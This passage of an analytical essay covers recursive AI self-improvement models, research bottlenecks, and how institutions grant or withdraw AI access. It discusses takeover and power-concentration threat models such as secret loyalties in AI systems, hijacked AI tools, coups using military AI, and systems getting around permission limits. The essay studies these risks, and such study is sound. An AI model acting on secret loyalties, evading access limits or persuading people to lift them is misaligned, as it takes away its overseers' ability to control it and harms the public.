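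Unlike code volume, that measures results, but results can improve for many reasons. Tom's Hardware had complained that Anthropic never separated the contribution of AI labor from those of computing power, data and human research. METR tried to separate them and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

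Readers have to take much of this on trust, since METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. Outside access did show, however, that one of Anthropic's public claims was more modest than the evidence behind it. In August, the company said publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

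### Choosing what to work on

Critics can accept all of these figures and still argue that people do the most important part of the work, choosing the problems. The companies' data support the claim that people still choose them. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was a minimal fraction. But planning takes few words, so a small share of the text could still contain important decisions.

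Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Claude is already good at this kind of work. Anthropic also argues that AI would speed up research even if it never learned to choose problems well. If setting the direction takes 5% of the effort and Claude does the rest, a researcher who spends all their time on direction can guide 20 times as much work as before.

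That calculation assumes that nothing else runs short. Anthropic has already found that its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that its staff have more new ideas than they can pursue. It now has Claude review every proposed code change too. A retrospective analysis found that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that caused past incidents on the company's website. But each check that passes from people to Claude also makes it easier for flaws that Claude cannot detect to reach its successor.

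## When self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

AI systems already help to build their successors, but progress will not necessarily keep accelerating as a result. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" Good wrote, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

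A better machine can design a better successor, but the next improvement may be harder to find. If the difficulty rises faster than the machine's ability, progress slows. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even full automation of AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion.

### Good's argument as an equation

Let A be some measure of how good an AI system is. Good's idea is that the rate at which A improves depends on A itself. The simplest way to write this is

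dA/dt = kA^p,

where k sets the overall speed and the power p determines how much a better system helps. Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is also 1.

| Power p | A at time 1 | A at time 1.8 | A at time 1.98 | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 | Keeps growing, by a shrinking percentage |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 7.2 | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 | Infinite at time 2 |

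When p is 1, a system that is twice as good improves twice as fast, so A grows by a constant percentage per unit of time. When p is 0.5, a system that is twice as good improves only 1.4 times as fast, so each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is 1.5, it improves 2.8 times as fast. The first doubling takes 0.59 units of time and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take a total of only 2 units.

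Mathematicians call that moment a singularity or vertical asymptote. Researchers who use such equations generally expect them to stop describing reality before then, perhaps after a very large rise in A, so they don't expect anything physical to become infinite.

### Two drags on research

Economists have a standard model of research, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, that can be used to work out p. In this model, L researchers improve a technology A at the rate

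dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

δ is a constant for how productive researchers are, and the other two Greek letters are drags. λ (lambda) covers duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as fast, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. β (beta) covers ideas that get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed group of researchers improves A by half as large a percentage each time A doubles.

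With a fixed number of human researchers and β above 0, the power of A is below 1 and growth slows. AI changes this because better software can supply more researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of compute. If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute C, the number of researchers is L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

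So p = 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. The extra researchers then more than make up for the growing difficulty of the work.

Chan and colleagues express the same condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the *returns to research effort*. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. At the break-even value of 1, each doubling of efficiency supplies just enough extra labor to pay for the next. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the letter r for the power, which is p here. The two quantities are related by

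p = 1 + β(r − 1),

so they pass 1 together but are otherwise usually different. If r is 1.4, p is 1.4 when β is 1 but only 1.2 when β is 0.5. Progress accelerates in both cases, but more slowly in the second.

This model describes a growing number of AI researchers, whereas Good had in mind machines of growing intelligence. Ord therefore calls it a model of a "labour explosion". It could understate what would happen, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. But nobody has a good way to convert intelligence into an equivalent number of researchers.

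### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation with a single power, any growth that outpaces every exponential also reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is a peculiarity of that equation. If A instead improves at the rate A log A, it eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at all times. Starting from 2, it reaches about 7 at time 1, 170 at time 2 and 1.1 million at time 3. Growth like this could occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew.

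Ord's more important result comes from treating improvement as a series of steps, since a new model must exist before it can help build the next one. The *generation time* is the time from one improvement to the further improvement it makes possible. If it is always at least a month, only finitely many steps fit before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so A cannot become infinite by then, however large the steps are.

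An asymptote therefore requires the generation time to approach zero quickly enough that the total time stays finite. Cycles of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on shrink too slowly, because their total length grows without limit. But if the cycles take 1 year, 1/4 year, 1/9 year and so on, infinitely many fit into about 20 months. There could then be an asymptote even if each improvement were smaller than the last, provided that their sum had no upper limit.

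Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers and then work twice as fast themselves. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, speed instead rises 32-fold in just under four years and then grows exponentially, by a factor of about 4,000 a year. Speed never becomes infinite in this version, but a society that had to adapt to such growth would hardly notice the difference.

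Ord thinks generation time probably has a minimum, and describes how an explosion might then unfold. Growth starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. It speeds up as AI shortens the generation time, then settles at a much faster exponential rate once that time reaches its minimum. Finally, growth levels off as the system approaches some limit, which could be the limit of its type of chip or algorithm rather than of intelligence itself.

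Self-improvement could widen an influence gap even if it produced only a constant speedup. If AI progress became ten times as fast and never accelerated again, each year would bring a decade's worth of advances at the old pace. A company six months behind the leader would trail by the equivalent of five years. For this to widen the influence gap, the leader's systems would also need the access to use their extra capability.

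### What the estimates of diminishing returns show

The main estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025). They used the number of papers in a field as a measure of research effort and compared it with how fast the field's software had become more efficient. Their central estimates for three areas of AI were between 1.2 and 1.9, all above break-even.

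The estimates are very uncertain, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models excludes fading progress.

Chan and colleagues worked out how fast progress would speed up if AI did all the research and these estimates held. Averaged across the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so p is 1.39. Each doubling of software efficiency then makes the growth rate 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as high, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the current pace for training efficiency. Nine doublings then take

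4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months,

by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The same arithmetic gives infinite efficiency at about 19 months, less than two months later, so the model must fail soon after the 17-month mark, if not before. The result also assumes that software can become several hundred times more efficient. There is a precedent for this, since Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. But the researchers who achieved this had rapidly growing compute, whereas the 17-month calculation holds compute fixed.

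The λ value of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If some effort is duplicated, λ should be at most 1. Setting λ to 1 while keeping r the same lowers β to 0.72, and the tenfold speedup then takes about 23 months. The conclusion still holds, but it depends on r staying well above 1.

There are reasons to doubt that self-improvement would accelerate. Ho and Whitfill explain that measuring research effort by counting papers in one field misses ideas from others, such as the computer vision work that inspired a technique used in the Transformer. They also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and compute. In logarithmic units, staff grew by about 0.85 a year, compute by 1.3 and software efficiency by 1.1. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, effort grew by about 1.15 a year. The ratio of efficiency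 growth to effort growth, r, is then 1.1/1.15, or roughly 0.96. A reasonable change in how one measures effort can therefore move the estimate of r from above the break-even value of 1 to below it.

Chan and colleagues add that compute grew rapidly throughout the period these estimates cover. Some gains credited to better software may have depended on bigger training runs, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

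The discussion so far concerns a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether current systems already help enough for progress to accelerate without more people or compute. They measure capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on this index than Opus 4.7. Algorithms must become roughly 15% more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. If the returns to research effort are 1, each point must therefore make research about 15% more productive for the next point to come as quickly.

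Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from the fourfold increase in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, and 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, so productivity rose by about 9% a point. Staff would have had to report more than a ninefold increase to reach 15% a point, and even the fourfold figure is probably too high. On this evidence, progress was not yet accelerating by itself. However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think later points are worth more than earlier ones.

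### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes compute. If an AI company had a million more researchers but no more processors, most of the researchers would be waiting to run experiments.

Ho and Whitfill estimate how much this could matter by assuming that compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and labor for one-third, and that each can partly replace the other. Doubling the number of researchers then multiplies effective research effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. These assumptions divide all their estimates of r by three. The highest central estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63, which is below 1, so progress would fade in all three areas.

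How far self-improvement goes depends on the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, perhaps by designing them more carefully, but below 1 the shortage eventually caps progress.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which means compute would not prevent an explosion.

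Whitfill and Wu then considered that, as the largest models grow, a company may have to run larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Instead of total compute, they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could afford. Each such experiment had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find over time, in which case human researchers could have started one without AI.

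The data are too limited to establish which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. Cunningham and colleagues, however, cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The exact ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

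Even if a compute bottleneck prevents endless acceleration, years of software progress could still take months. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula in which compute and labor are mild complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast. If the two inputs have equal weight, a thousandfold increase in research labor would make it about 10 times as fast.

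Experiments on small models are the most obvious way around the bottleneck. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might improve those predictions. But a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, as the agents' solution to Anthropic's supervision problem did.

### Data

Models also need training data. According to Chan and colleagues, internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that are more capable than they are. Developers have partly replaced such data by letting models attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. This works best when a computer can check the answer quickly, as in mathematics and programming.

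AI research has many tasks of this kind. An agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it finishes sooner, whereas in biology it may have to wait weeks for cells to grow. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities, so AI systems could rapidly get better at improving AI while progressing much more slowly at running a hospital or negotiating with a government.

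Such an acceleration would increase AI systems' influence mainly where narrow capabilities are useful, such as in cybersecurity. The effect might broaden if these systems discovered an algorithm that let models learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field where data is scarce.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

If AI does 90% of research tasks instantly and people do the rest, the human work limits the pace. The limit depends on how well fast progress on some tasks can make up for slow progress on others. If it can't at all, research can become at most ten times as fast, with people concentrating on the remaining 10% of tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, the maximum is about 370 times.

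Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the value of 0.61 in a model where AI takes over more and more tasks but never all of them. In this model, an explosion requires the share of tasks left to people to shrink fast enough and AI to get more work out of each unit of compute. If AI learned new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company would have to spread the same processors over more and more tasks. Research would end up waiting for people to finish their tasks if AI only became more efficient.

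Tadepalli estimates how fast the human share of research tasks is shrinking from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person. The length AI can complete has recently doubled about every 131 days. Given how task lengths are distributed in METR's tests, each doubling would let AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. After allowing for the part of the trend that doesn't come from better software, the return on learning new tasks is 3.45, far above the break-even value of 1. The return on efficiency is only 1.07.

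When Tadepalli varied the inputs at random within plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. This figure depends on the ranges and on the model being right, so it is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of cases, which is a more informative result. Published estimates of efficiency gains differ by more than a factor of ten, and knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

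The result for new tasks is probably less certain than the figure of 3.45 suggests, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and do not test how well an AI chooses what to work on. Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it tests only whether AI labor can replace human labor.

Uneven automation could produce a growth spurt that soon ends. Suppose training a model involves two processes with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the cost of that process to almost nothing, the total cost falls by only about half. Progress is rapid for a while, then stalls until AI can also improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI is better at some parts of model training than others.

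### Long training runs

A major training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every improvement had to wait for a new run, there would be at most four generations a year. By Ord's argument, this limit rules out an asymptote, but it still allows rapid growth. Four generations that were each 1.8 times as good as the last would compound to a tenfold improvement in a year.

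Developers can also improve a model without starting again, by training it further or by improving its tools and the software around it. These cycles can be as short as a few seconds, but Ord doubts that they could sustain an intelligence explosion by themselves. An agent that keeps rewriting its own software while the underlying model stays the same will probably run out of useful changes.

More efficient training could also shorten the long runs. But a company that halves the compute needed to train a model can use the full saving either to finish in half the time, which shortens the cycle, or to train a better model in the same time, which increases the gain per cycle.

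### When one improvement leads to more than one

Epidemiologists use a reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects, to tell whether an outbreak will grow. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to improvements in AI. Slightly relabelled, the formula is

R = χa/h.

Here, a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, and χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives review, testing and training to reach the next system. The last term, h, is how much harder the same gain makes research. Small gains grow from one cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

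Suppose a gain could make later research 10% more productive, but only half of that benefit takes effect, and research becomes 4% harder. R is then 5% divided by 4%, or 1.25. If human reviewers cannot keep up and only 30% of the benefit takes effect, R falls to 0.75. The speed of human review can therefore determine whether improvement sustains itself, even if the AI system stays the same.

In the simple model of fully automated research, where the whole benefit of better models feeds back into research, R equals λ/β, the returns to research effort. Burtsev's version is more useful for a company where people still do part of the work, and it separates the speed of progress from R. Doubling research spending can speed up progress without changing R. A company can therefore improve its models very quickly with R below 1, or pass 1 without any visible change in pace, so a steep line on a benchmark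 chart doesn't show whether R is above 1.

The delay before an improvement feeds back into research limits the speed of self-amplification. However much a company spends, a small gain cannot grow faster than the exponential rate ln R/τ, where τ (tau) is that delay. With R at 1.25 and a delay of six months, the gain takes at least about 18 months to double, and halving the delay halves that minimum.

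Several companies can also cross the threshold together when none would cross it alone. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.8 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Their combined R is 1.1, which an assessment of either company alone would miss.

Amplification may not last. In Burtsev's scenarios, research gets harder as AI approaches the limit of current methods, which pushes R back below 1 until someone finds a new approach. Burtsev varies only a, the strength of the feedback, and records when AI passes two capability thresholds, at 50% and 80% of the way to the limit.

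| Strength of feedback, a | Years to the lower threshold | Years to the higher threshold | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

These figures are illustrations, because nobody has measured a, and Burtsev chose the 24 years in the top row to match expert surveys. When a is 0.5, R never exceeds 1, yet AI reaches the higher threshold 22 years sooner than without feedback. When a is 3, R rises above 1 for a time but falls back below 1 before AI reaches even the lower threshold. The lead gained while R was above 1 remains.

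## Authority and access that institutions give to AI systems

However quickly an AI system improves, it cannot approve a loan or carry taxi passengers until someone allows it to, usually an institution such as a company, a regulator or a government department. The institution may also lend the system its own authority, which Patel considers the main source of power. A letter refusing someone a benefit has force because landlords, banks and courts accept it, whether an official or a program wrote it.

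### Grades of access

Suppose a city brings an AI system into the office that handles housing benefit. It could grant several kinds of access.

| Grade of access | What the system does | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reads applications and bank statements | It can change nothing, though it could leak what it reads |
| Proposing | Recommends accepting or refusing an application | An officer can ignore the recommendation |
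| Acting with approval | Drafts a decision and sends it once an officer agrees | An officer can stop each decision |
| Acting alone | Sends decisions itself | Officers learn of mistakes afterwards, from records or complaints |
| Spending | Pays benefits from the office's account | The budget, and the bank |
| Directing people or other systems | Tells inspectors which homes to visit | Inspectors can object, but other software may simply comply |
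| Taking steps that cannot be undone | Stops a payment, after which a family loses its home | Only a check beforehand |

An office can combine these in different ways. It might let the system direct inspectors but make every payment wait for approval.

The formal grade can also understate a system's influence. Suppose officers refuse 98% of the applicants whom the system recommends refusing, and would have refused 10% of them without its advice. By Dahl's measure, the system's power over those decisions is 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88. If the system could refuse the applicants by itself, its power would be 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90, so requiring the officers' approval barely reduces it.

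Some companies already let AI systems make consequential decisions alone. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). A car has to decide when to brake before anyone could approve the decision, and nobody can undo a collision. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that automated systems already make some decisions in trading, logistics and product recommendation, although people still make most economic decisions.

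### How delegation becomes hard to reverse

An office that delegates a decision to an AI system can usually take it back at first. Taking it back may become harder, even if nobody intends this, because the office changes once it relies on the system.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a mistaken decision costs the benefits office $200 to put right. An officer can review a decision for $5 and catches 80% of mistakes. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, each review saves an average of

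0.05 × 0.80 × $200 = $8,

so it is worth the $5. When a better model cuts the error rate to 1%, a review saves only $1.60, and the office sensibly stops reviewing.

A few years later, a change in the law raises the system's error rate back to 5%. By then the officers are out of practice and catch only 40% of mistakes. Each review now saves $4 but costs $5, so the office does not bring reviews back. The same error rate justified them before, when they paid for themselves at any rate above about 3.1%, but the rate must now exceed 6.25%. If the office still employs officers, it could retrain them at a further cost.

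Competition adds to the pressure to stop human review. At the 1% error rate, an insurer that kept reviewing would be $3.40 a claim worse off than a rival with the same costs that stopped. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to fall behind, perhaps until they can no longer compete. They also expect people to stop learning skills that AI seems likely to take over, which makes it easier and more necessary to replace those people with AI.

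The calculation changes if a few mistakes are very expensive. If one mistake in a hundred costs $50,000 and the rest cost $200, the average is $698. Review by a practised officer then saves about $5.60 per decision even at a 1% error rate, so it is still worthwhile. An institution therefore has good reason to keep reviewing decisions it cannot undo long after it has stopped checking the rest. But it may underestimate the expensive mistakes, because they are rare and the harm often falls on someone else, such as a family that loses its home.

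### Why institutions have served people

One office's dependence on AI matters little by itself, but Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if most institutions became dependent in the same way. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, and partly because institutions have needed people to do the work. They think this need for workers may matter even more.

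Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labor. Firms make what people want because people have money, which most of them earn by working. Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The need for educated workers and a motivated army encouraged governments to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

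If AI systems did most of this work, institutions would have less incentive to look after people, even if no AI system sought power. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. A government that raised most of its taxes from AI companies would lose less by neglecting its schools, and one with automated security forces would have less to fear from protests.

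People could lose influence relative to AI systems even while getting richer. If an economy grew tenfold while the share of its resources directed by people rather than AI systems fell from 90% to 20%, people would direct 2.2 times as much as before and AI systems 80 times as much. The ratio of AI-directed to human-directed resources would rise 36-fold, from 1/9 to 4. People could also lose influence in absolute terms if AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, until some people could not afford necessities.

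Institutions may fail to correct one another. If AI took people's jobs, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people dependent on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Companies that profit from automation could also spend some of the profit on lobbying against the tax.

The comparison with oil states only partly supports the argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that helped to create them. However, Norway still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers, so its case does not show whether such institutions would last in a state that hardly needed its citizens at all.

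*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts in which people lose power gradually assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted. Unemployed voters might interrupt it, especially early on, when governments still need their consent. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales argues that people could become radically powerless only if AI systems became extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. Even if both objections are right, people could still have less say than they do now for a long time.

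### Slow adoption and the choice to withhold access

The best-known opposing view comes from the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

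They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect the large economic effects to take decades. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system, for example, still has to change how its doctors work and satisfy its regulator. In the future they describe, AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025, but people and organizations still have most of the control, and supervising AI is a growing part of many jobs.

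On this view, institutions decide whether to grant an AI system access for each use, and they can refuse. A benefits office, for example, does not have to let its system stop payments just because the system is capable of doing so.

The economic evidence so far is consistent with AI having slow effects. *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, May 2026) cites the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American unemployment was below 5% and GDP growth was about average. But these figures are weak evidence of how much access institutions have given to AI systems. An office could hand all its decisions to an AI system without affecting unemployment if it kept its staff for other work.

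The speed of adoption also depends on the level of access. Anyone can ask a chatbot for advice within a minute, whereas letting a system spend public money may take new rules, contracts and audits. This supports the idea that authority will spread slowly, except where people follow advice without checking it.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. It also denies that controlling AI systems is enough if their aims do not match what people want. The second point applies to access because limiting a system's permissions is a form of control, and it works only as long as the system cannot get around the limits or persuade someone to lift them.

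Kapoor and Narayanan accept an important exception to slow adoption. An attacker can cause harm with AI without waiting for any organization to change how it works. They want to address that risk mainly through resilience, meaning better defenses throughout society and faster recovery from attacks. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) also argues that the framework is correct unless something such as recursive self-improvement causes a sudden break.

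They also now ask more of institutions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organizational change to set the pace, but say adapting to advanced AI will require dramatic institutional change. They criticize people who would keep existing arrangements whatever the consequences, and cite resistance to self-driving cars, which are safer than human drivers. So even leading defenders of human control want institutions to grant AI more access where it performs well. They differ from Kulveit and colleagues mainly over whether institutions could still withdraw that access.

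### When institutions took access back

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. Fortune reports that several cars had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but its cars were still operating on city streets a week later.

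The state acted even though Waymo's cars had a good average record. In the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The ban also matched the problem, since it removed one kind of access and left the rest in place.

It was a fairly easy case, however, because passengers could take the slower streets or ride with a human driver, and the company cooperated. A ban on all driverless cars would do more harm. If people drove the same trips at the human crash rate, they would have about 5.6 times as many injury crashes (1/0.18). The better a system is than the people it replaces, the more harm withdrawing its access does, even if people still have the skill to replace it.

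Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a broader withdrawal on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned 19 days later. The government could take the models away from all the customers who relied on them by acting against one company, which is far easier than finding and stopping thousands of separate copies.

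A government can withdraw a particular model quickly but may struggle to cut off access to its capabilities, because customers could turn to other companies' models or to models whose weights anyone can download. Kapoor and Narayanan say widely available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones.

Suppliers can refuse access too, but their refusal may not prevent the use if they have rivals. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, a magazine essay critical of the government, the Trump administration banned Anthropic from government contracts in February 2026 after the company refused to let the government use its product for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. The essay adds that other AI companies, notably OpenAI, quickly offered to do what Anthropic would not.

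These cases support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that institutions can still say no. None of them tests what Kulveit and colleagues fear most, an institution that no longer has people able to do the work. A closer test would be for a hospital or tax office to switch off its main AI system for a month and measure how much of its work the staff could still do.

### Who gains from the access

When hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, they hijacked one of the exchange's own AI tools, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026). The hackers thus used access that Binance had granted the tool for the exchange's benefit.

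A president or chief executive who lawfully controls an AI system could gain from its access in the same way. Rose Hadshar examined this danger with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar explains that large undertakings have always needed many people, who had to be persuaded that the work was at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. A small group with a large AI workforce would need to persuade far fewer people.

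The number of people a plot needs matters because any of them might refuse or raise the alarm. Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance of doing so. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000 for a plot that needs 1,000 people (0.99^1000), and 82% for one that needs 20.

Like soldiers, AI systems could refuse unlawful orders, if developers trained them to. But a thousand copies of one model would probably all refuse or all obey, so together they would provide roughly one check, while a thousand soldiers provide many. Whether the copies refused would depend heavily on how the developer trained the model and who could change that training.

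Hadshar describes three ways for someone to gain control of enough military AI systems to stage a coup:

- **A flawed command structure.** The military trains its systems to obey a particular official instead of the law.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone builds systems that appear to work as intended but secretly serve a person or small group, perhaps through several generations of models.
- **Hacking.** A company or country with a large lead in cyberattacks takes over many systems at once, or disables them.

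A very large lead in AI might also let a group persuade others to give up power, or build a secret military force. Hadshar admits such scenarios may sound far-fetched, and hopes militaries will be cautious. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power because they persuaded the other forces not to intervene.

Wealth is a slower route to power. A company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and if it kept growing faster than everyone else for long enough, it would end up with most of the world's resources. It might also run the AI advisers and news services that people use to follow events, which would make it harder for people to organize against the company. Hadshar is especially worried about these routes in combination, because money, information and political control can each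 help secure the others.

Some forces work against the concentration of power. Competition between developers could keep good models widely available, and AI could make governments more transparent. Most people in power also have reason to stop a rival from taking complete control.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists "grand challenges" that fast AI progress would bring, including mechanisms that concentrate power. One risk is that the people who control superintelligent AI could take over, even if the AI does exactly what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that institutions might have too little time to respond. Living through a century of technological change in ten years would be like living through a normal century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

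They propose spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. This would make it somewhat harder for a government to withdraw a dangerous model. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would need ever more control over which models companies may release. Whoever had that control could also decide who else gets to use the best systems.

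This kind of concentration does not necessarily increase AI systems' own influence. If a general commands an obedient automated army, changing the general's orders changes what the army does, so the influence is the general's by the test used for the trading program. Everyone else could still lose as much influence as they would if the AI systems held it themselves.

### The dispute of November 2026

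In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should give to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 25, reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should.

The case for handing control to AI resembles the benefits office's reason for dropping review. Advocates argue that once AI prevents disasters or cures diseases more reliably than people do, keeping people in charge leads to more deaths. They cite self-driving cars as a model. Mills also collected past remarks by Amodei, who told *The New York Times* in February that AI should take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they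 made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

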